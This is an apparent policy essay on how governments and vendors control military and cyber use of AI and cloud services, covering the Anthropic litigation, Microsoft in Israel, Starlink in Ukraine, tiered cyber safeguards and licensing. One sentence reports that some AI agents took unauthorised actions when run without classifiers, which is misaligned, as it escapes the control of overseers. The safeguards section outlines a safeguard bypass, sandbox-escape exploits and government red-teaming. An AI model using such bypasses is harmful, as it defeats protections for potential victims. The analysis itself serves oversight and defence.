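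Lin answered that the government later claimed to fear hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. If that fear was genuine, signing the contract would not have removed it. This is a good reason to doubt the official explanation, but it does not show that the government acted because of speech, since Hegseth might have wanted to punish a supplier for refusing his terms. The best evidence of retaliation is what the government wrote and how far it went. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the president ordered agencies with no role in defence to do the same.

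The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin accepted that national security decisions deserve deference, but she wanted some articulable reason to suspect sabotage and found none. The majority in Washington treated weighing the risks of a new technology as Hegseth's responsibility. If judges defer whenever a model is too opaque for anyone to rule out a hidden flaw, they will defer in every case about a large language model. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box systems, so opacity cannot explain why it designated only this supplier.

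### What the ruling means for safeguards

The D.C. Circuit's definition appears to cover every major developer, because all of them train their models to decline some requests. On Katsas's reading, that training manipulates the product. Suppose Claude Gov refuses the Pentagon analyst's request for profiles of two hundred people. It would not matter whether Anthropic trained that refusal to protect privacy or because the model kept confusing people who share a name, since either way Anthropic has restricted what the product does.

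Safeguards that a vendor can change remotely fit the definition even more easily. The National Law Review gives the examples of an application developer, which can "manipulate" the application by pushing out software updates, and an online software provider, which could "deny" the government access by cutting it off for nonpayment. Both are normal commercial arrangements. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon goes further, since OpenAI claims full discretion over classifiers that it can update while people are using the system. The Pentagon is unlikely to designate a supplier whose safeguards it accepted, but OpenAI would be at risk if the department changed its mind.

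Even when a vendor meets the definition, the secretary can designate it only after finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would reasonably suffice. These conditions could protect most vendors if courts enforced them strictly. They look weak after this ruling, because the majority accepted the convenience of cutting off the vendor entirely as a reason to reject narrower measures.

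A developer would gain only a little protection by keeping its limits in the contract and out of the model. Anthropic's red lines were already contractual, and the court accepted that a company with strong views about its contract might later build them into its software. A promise to adjust safeguards on request, like the one Google has reportedly made, would probably protect a vendor more, because it addresses the Pentagon's fear that the product won't do something the department thinks it has paid for.

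The ruling may also discourage developers from disclosing what they train their models to refuse. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Developers often publish such restrictions, and customers benefit from knowing them. If these statements help the government exclude a supplier, some developers will disclose less, and the Pentagon will have to find more of the refusals through its own testing.

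The majority's approach reflects a sensible idea, that a commander whose system refuses an order during an operation has the same problem whether the vendor acted from malice or conscience. A law about reliable supply might reasonably cover both. But the two cases call for different responses. The government needs to act fast and without warning against a saboteur, who might hide the evidence. It can ask an open and cooperative supplier which tasks the model refuses, and replace the model where those refusals matter. The majority allowed the emergency response even though Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

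Technology companies objected to the breadth of the decision. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the ruling "completely validates" the department's position, according to ETV Bharat.

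### Where the litigation stands

The section 4713 designation remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. Clauses in individual contracts forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers indirect uses, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to avoid breaching the clause. If many do, the designation will have some of the same effect as the wider boycott that Lin held unlawful.

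Her judgment also stands. A later National Law Review article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, reported that she had granted a permanent injunction and that the California case had seen no further action, which suggests that the government had not appealed by about mid-October. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

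On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. But Henderson's dissent offers the other judges a narrower reading, and they may be uneasy about a definition that covers almost any supplier of modern software.

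## Microsoft in Israel and Starlink in Ukraine: vendors that limited a military's service

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, though Anthropic could not have done so. Microsoft and SpaceX could restrict services that armed forces were using, and both did. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In 2022 and 2023 SpaceX limited where and how Ukraine's forces could use Starlink, its satellite internet service. Starlink is not an AI model, but the comparison is fair because a private company ran it remotely and an army at war depended on it.

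### The archive on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls its own servers could hold. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

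According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

Several of the intelligence sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Three said the army had used it to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said colleagues searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone without a good reason. The Israeli military told the reporters that it follows international law and that its agreements with companies are legally supervised.

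In May 2025, after a first review prompted by concerns from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft said the August article contained "additional and precise allegations", and on 15 August it opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. It announced the cut-off on 25 September, seven weeks after the article appeared.

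Much of the difference between the two reviews probably came from the reporters, who told Microsoft which unit, country and kind of data to look for. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), thanked the Guardian and wrote that its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), an advocacy group, treats the fact that a newspaper found the misuse as a failure of Microsoft's human rights checks. That criticism is fair as applied to the first review, which cleared the ministry on evidence that could not support that conclusion.

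### What Microsoft could check without reading the files

Microsoft examined its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because it promises not to open customers' files in this type of investigation. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

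Such records can show how much a customer stores, where, and which services it pays for. They may also include employees' messages to one another about a project. But they can't show that a file is a phone call, or that the caller is a civilian. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor Covington examined the contents, so exactly what the unit kept on Azure is still unconfirmed.

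Microsoft dealt with this gap partly by giving the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary reports no change to the decision, so presumably they did not persuade Microsoft or did not try. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule without reading anyone's files, though an intelligence agency may be unable to prove that it complied without revealing secrets.

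It also works best when the misuse involves a lot of data. Thousands of terabytes of audio in a Dutch data centre are easy to find on a bill, but text transcripts of the same calls would need perhaps a thousandth of the space. If the analyst from the first section stored profiles of two hundred people on Azure, the files would be too small to notice, and Microsoft couldn't tell them from a staff directory by looking at its accounts.

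Some people at Microsoft may have known more than the accounts revealed. The leaked documents describe daily contact between its engineers and Unit 8200 while they designed a segregated area of Azure for the unit, and one source said that some of these engineers had served in the unit. Another source said that nobody was supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what the data was, but it would have been easy to guess, since the customer had run out of server space for audio files. Microsoft said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

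Both accounts could be true if the local staff knew and headquarters did not. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli managers were open with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems. The head of the subsidiary and several governance managers left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Microsoft did not mention the departures in its published summary.

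This weakens one hope for OpenAI's Pentagon deal, that cleared engineers working alongside the military would notice misuse and report it. Microsoft had people close to the customer for years, but the warning came from a newspaper. Security clearances may be part of the reason, because they can forbid employees to tell head office what the customer is doing. Microsoft's inquiry ended in June 2026 with a list of reforms. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that they include a review of how the company oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States, which suggests that Microsoft sees a problem there. Microsoft is also tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and has opened an anonymous channel for employees who suspect misuse. The channel is probably the most useful of these reforms, since none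 of them lets Microsoft see what customers store.

### The rule Microsoft enforced and the services it left running

Smith relied on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which the company says prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades, and he did not accuse Israel of breaking any law. The ministry had accepted the terms in an ordinary commercial contract. Anthropic had a similar ban on mass domestic surveillance, but Microsoft could enforce its own without going to court because the storage and AI services ran on its machines.

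Microsoft cut off only "specified" subscriptions belonging to one unit, and went on selling the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation. It also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft cannot see software that the ministry runs on its own servers, or government clouds that other companies operate, so neither the review nor the cut-off could cover them.

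Microsoft could not, however, separate permitted from prohibited work within the subscriptions it disabled. If the unit kept recordings of a known bomb-maker beside those of his neighbours, it lost access to both. A company that has promised not to look inside an account can only leave it on or turn it off, whereas a classifier can at least try to tell one request from another. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, argues that if a cloud company disabled the machine learning tools an army uses for targeting or logistics, brigades could suddenly lose the ability to coordinate in real time during battle.

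Nothing like that seems to have happened to Unit 8200. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said that the unit had expected the move, backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. Officials have an obvious reason to say this, but the unit had ample warning, since the article appeared seven weeks before the cut-off and Microsoft announced its review publicly.

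The data had probably been moved by then. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats the Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes had been held in the Dutch data centre and was hastily moved after the investigation came out. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this, and in its own summary, Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud. The military had earlier denied that Microsoft stored or processed any data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its records.

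Microsoft's action ended its own part in the alleged surveillance but most likely did not end the surveillance itself. Smith had promised no more than that. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and a company can keep that promise even if its customer moves to a rival. The cut-off therefore probably did little to protect Palestinians' privacy.

### Where Starlink worked, and for what

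SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. A cyberattack had just disrupted another satellite network that Ukraine's military used, and soldiers soon relied on Starlink to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery. Users connect through a small dish, and SpaceX decides where the dishes work, so it can limit service by location without knowing what people are sending.

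SpaceX kept Starlink off in much of the territory that Russia held, which also helped to deny it to Russian troops. But when the front moved, the restriction cut off Ukrainian troops too. In October 2022 the Financial Times reported that Ukrainian soldiers had lost their connections while advancing into areas they were liberating.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more deliberate cutoff, citing three people familiar with the order. It said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred dishes went offline. Troops lost communications, drones surveying Russian forces lost their connection, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this is the best example so far of a vendor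 switching off a service during a battle, but the evidence is anonymous accounts given almost three years later.

The better-known episode, off Crimea in September 2022, was a refusal to activate Starlink rather than a shutdown. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage extended to Crimea. The Washington Post, which had published an extract, corrected it.

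The correction matters to how one judges Musk, because a vendor that withdraws a service during an attack breaks an expectation it created, while one that declines to extend the service refuses a new request. The result was the same for the Ukrainian crews, because they had planned the operation without knowing about the limit. SpaceX could have prevented much of this by giving Ukraine's commanders an accurate map of its coverage, if they did not already have one.

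Musk said that activating the service would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war and might have led to a much larger conflict. He later added that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have complied if the president had ordered him to turn it on. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the ships Musk had spared later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine attacked the same fleet with drones at the end of October 2022, and the escalation Musk feared did not follow. He could not have known that in September, but governments are much better equipped than an internet provider to judge how Russia would react to an attack on its fleet.

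SpaceX also restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink in areas where the service worked. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that military communications were acceptable but that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive use, and had taken steps, which she did not describe, to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it. The distinction between communications and offensive use is hard to apply from a distance, since a drone can carry a camera one day and a bomb the next, and soldiers can fire on coordinates they receive over an approved connection.

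### Governments buy control

Israel had foreseen something like Microsoft's decision. In a 2022 internal opinion quoted by +972 Magazine, its Justice Ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The government had already chosen Google and Amazon, not Microsoft, for its main cloud programme, Project Nimbus. The two companies signed the $1.2 billion contract in 2021 and agreed to build data centres in Israel.

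The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 report, describes leaked Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the Nimbus contract. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Guardian found that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or revoking Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of use. The Israel Democracy Institute is less confident and says that "acceptable use" clauses still apply to Nimbus. The leaked text is better evidence than the institute's account, if the Guardian has read it correctly. But Google and Amazon still operate the machines, so they could physically limit service as Microsoft did. Israel would then have to enforce its contract, perhaps in the middle of a war.

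Globes has since reported estimates that Israeli defence units moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google within a few months, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. The cut-off was probably not the only cause, because the government had been pushing its agencies towards Nimbus since 2021. But the ministry had been slow to move, and the cut-off may well have ended that delay.

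The United States bought control over part of the Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in 2022 to take over the cost of the service, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine but withheld the details. The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk's Unmatched Power in the Stars* (2023) that the deal covered 400 to 500 new dishes and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Ukraine had more than 42,000 dishes at the time, including those in hospitals and businesses, so the Pentagon had authority over about 1 percent of them. That may have been enough to protect the most sensitive missions from another refusal.

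SpaceX also sells this kind of arrangement. In December 2022 it unveiled Starshield, a service for governments that, according to Isaacson, lets the buyer decide how to use the satellites and equipment. The US Space Force awarded SpaceX a Starshield contract worth up to $70 million in September 2023. The arrangement also benefited SpaceX, which no longer had to decide which military operations to support.

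Berger, a legal scholar, expects more governments to become cautious. He argues that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Few countries can build their own satellite network or a cloud on the scale of Microsoft's, so most will have to settle for better contracts, a second supplier or an ally's protection.

Ukraine relied on an ally, so the Pentagon's contract could protect it from a decision by SpaceX but not from one by the US government. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk said the report was false.

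## Cyber-capable models released with two levels of safeguards

Microsoft and SpaceX restricted services that armed forces already depended on. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to set limits for different users at release. They gave the public a model with strict safeguards against hacking and gave approved users a version that refuses fewer requests. The companies mostly chose the approved users themselves, but the US government intervened twice in June. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, and it asked OpenAI to begin a release with government-approved customers.

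### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A hospital's security team might ask a model to find flaws in its patient-record software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. The team needs the exploit to show that the flaw is serious and to test the repair. A criminal with a copy of the software could send identical requests. GSA's draft ban on refusals had the same problem. Two levels of safeguards partly solve it by taking account of who is asking.

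Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in some areas. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Fable's classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this last group a "safety margin" and says the company made it larger than in any earlier launch. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only harmless material. The margin hinders the hospital team, because Fable would probably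 hand even the team's first request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected such complaints and told Fortune (2026) that it might block some benign requests at first but wanted to make the model widely available as soon as it safely could.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its own risk framework. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that threshold, which OpenAI defines as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective "sandbox"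 and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI controls the looser settings through Daybreak, its access programme for security work. The programme has two levels, Blue for ordinary defence and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

| Version | Intended users | Treatment of cyber requests | Who admits users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General public | Classifiers send blocked requests to Opus 4.8 | Open to customers |
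| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Some safeguards lifted | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Astra, standard | General users | Standard safeguards | Open to customers |
| Astra with Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Standard safeguards | OpenAI |
| Astra with Daybreak Red | Approved organisations doing advanced security work | Reduced refusals | OpenAI |

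### How users qualify

Applicants for Daybreak may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do, and verify their identity. OpenAI considers this alongside the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a physical security key to protect their account. Red is for organisations and involves stronger verification. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval, and requests to it through OpenAI's programming interface must come from an approved internet address.

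These checks confirm a user's identity but can't establish what the user will do. OpenAI's rules require customers to have permission to test a system, but OpenAI cannot simply check that the customer owns it, because legitimate testing companies often work on other people's systems. A dishonest employee at the hospital would also pass most of the checks. OpenAI therefore keeps some safeguards running even for Red users and requires customers to turn on the looser settings for particular people or projects.

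The opposite mistake, keeping out people who would use the model well, has been common. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explains that OpenAI designed the model to refuse fewer risky tasks that have both defensive and offensive uses.

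On 1 September OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers advanced cyber access to Astra and then expand that access through Daybreak Blue. In November its help page still limited Astra's reduced refusals to Red customers, although OpenAI said it was working on extending them. Since OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams, most approved defenders get no more cyber help from Astra than the public does. They can switch to GPT-6 Sol, which refuses less for Blue users.

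Anthropic gives users access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. They included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Existing users could move to Mythos 5 when it came out. Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access* reported that Anthropic also planned to give access to selected organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

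The US government's role in Glasswing is less clear. Anthropic describes the programme as a collaboration with the government, and says it consulted the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the government's wider approach to powerful models. It does not say which agencies, if any, use Mythos. The talks about Mythos that Judge Lin mentioned suggest that officials saw some value in the model, but are weak evidence that any agency was using it.

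### Why the government stopped Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models. Axios attributes it to the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

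The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Jacobs notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

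Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If those tests are right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report can repeat the tests fairly easily.

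The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world, and Fable was the same model with a set of safeguards. Someone had just found a gap in those safeguards. Officials could not know in the first few hours whether the gap was small, and attackers could have used the model while officials investigated.

The order was still badly matched to that risk. An American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so a ban based on nationality would have left much of the danger in place if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had looser safeguards and did not need Amazon's technique. Officials may have had separate worries about foreign users of Mythos, but they did not mention any in the letter.

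The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI. Steptoe, another law firm, warned clients that a model they had built into their work could become unavailable without notice. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology consultancy, reported that House members from both parties asked for the directive's legal justification in a letter of 18 June.

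### What changed before Fable returned

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. The main technical change Anthropic describes is a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information given may be too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable would resist other techniques.

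The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, but it then blocked that work to get its model back into service. The government therefore influenced where Anthropic set its safeguards through its power to stop the service, without writing a rule about classifiers.

Anthropic also made several promises. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft considers:

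- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort an attacker would need to use it;
- how easily someone could find it.

Amazon's technique shows why the rating may not settle such disputes. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first two criteria because it was narrow and weaker models could do the same. But it might score high on the third if a simple request to fix some code was enough. A company could emphasise the first score and a government the third, and both would be using the framework correctly. They would have to agree in advance which combination of scores justifies stopping a model.

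### OpenAI's government-approved customers

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up voluntary testing of powerful models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, explains that the government can have up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The Commerce Department could still stop Fable because its export controls did not depend on this framework.

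In late June, before the testing framework was ready, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The two White House offices that made the request wanted time to develop their security tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) gives another reason for the delay, which was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

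About 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, but OpenAI did not name them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple process in which OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

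Axios's source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the June order forbids mandatory licensing. The official described the order correctly, but Commerce had just forced a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI would have taken a risk by refusing. Fear was probably not its only motive, since the source also said OpenAI had been working with officials since before the Fable suspension. OpenAI publicly called the limited release voluntary but objected to this kind of process as a long-term default.

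OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6's main version, Sol, below its critical threshold because Sol found the beginnings of exploits in Firefox and Chrome but did not produce a working one. Astra did produce a working exploit, but in its September announcement OpenAI attributes the limits on Astra to its own framework and does not mention a government test or request. Officials may have been involved privately, but if they weren't, the government restricted Sol, the less dangerous model, more tightly than Astra.

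The White House finalised its testing framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, the president and six companies signed an accord based on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

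### What government testers found

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models and safeguards but do not license them. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations, spending thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Amazon's later discovery is consistent with this result, because many narrow jailbreaks can remain even when testers find no universal one.

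After the suspension, CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts thought well of safeguards that another part of the government had treated as inadequate. But Anthropic does not say how many attacks the researchers tried or how many succeeded, so outsiders cannot check a verdict that favours the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this kind of reliance on "institutional faith" and calls for verifiable evidence.

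*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that in 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. A demonstration attack got past the agent's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI said CAISI had to chain several exploits and combine methods from cybersecurity and machine learning. The outside testing worked as intended here, though it concerned attacks on the product rather than users asking it to hack others.

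From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them on a weekly cycle, using tools that OpenAI did not give the public. Continuous testing suits classifiers that developers change often, because a test from before the launch provides little evidence about a classifier introduced later.

Most of this testing concerns people misusing a model. Safeguards also have to stop models from taking unauthorised actions of their own, as some agents have done when testers ran them without classifiers. Vetting customers doesn't reduce that risk, and approved users with fewer safeguards may be more exposed to it.

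### Should the state license access?

A developer can see what an account does, at least on its own servers, but knows little about the people behind it. Suppose a small security company applies for Daybreak Red with genuine documents and a plausible list of clients. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign intelligence service secretly funds the company. OpenAI could not learn this from the application, and the agency would not see the company's prompts unless OpenAI shared them, so neither could judge the applicant well alone.

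This is the best reason for the state to take part in admissions. A licence would also apply across developers, so an applicant OpenAI rejected as dangerous could not then apply to Anthropic. Developers have a commercial interest in approving applicants, because approved customers pay them, while the victims of an attack are usually strangers. A licensing authority could be accountable to the public for both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, if the law required it to explain its decisions.

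The events of June are also the best evidence against licensing, at least in the form the United States tried. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called it an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Officials who can choose customers without published criteria can favour their allies or punish a company for political reasons. This worry is realistic because the same administration has already penalised one of the applicants' suppliers over a contract dispute.

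Government licensing of the version with fewer safeguards could slow defenders more than attackers. A hospital would have to wait for approval before using it to repair software, while a criminal could use a weaker model without comparable safeguards. Foreign defenders might have the most trouble getting approval, even though an American company's software may depend on code they maintain. A government also has a conflict of interest, because its intelligence agencies sometimes want to exploit flaws that defenders want to repair.

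Many of these objections are about how a government decides, and a statute could address them with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic objected to the Fable order but supported something similar for releases, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Appeals would be difficult when the evidence is secret, but a judge or an independent reviewer with a clearance could examine it.

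The case for a state role is much stronger for Mythos or Daybreak Red than for Fable. The restricted versions have few users and the most dangerous capabilities, so officials could check each organisation against what they know about threats. They could not do that for Fable, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even for the restricted versions, I think it would be better to let the government object to an applicant within a short deadline than to require its permission. The developer would still have to assess every applicant, and an agency could not hold up the hospital's application by failing to respond.

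## China and the European Union: safeguards set or reviewed by law

American officials changed the safeguards on Fable 5 through export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose. China and the European Union have written rules specifically for generative AI. China's rules list the kinds of content that a public chatbot must not produce, and regulators test services before launch. The EU's AI Act lets developers of the most powerful models choose their own safeguards, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine those safeguards and demand better ones.

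### China's filing system

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

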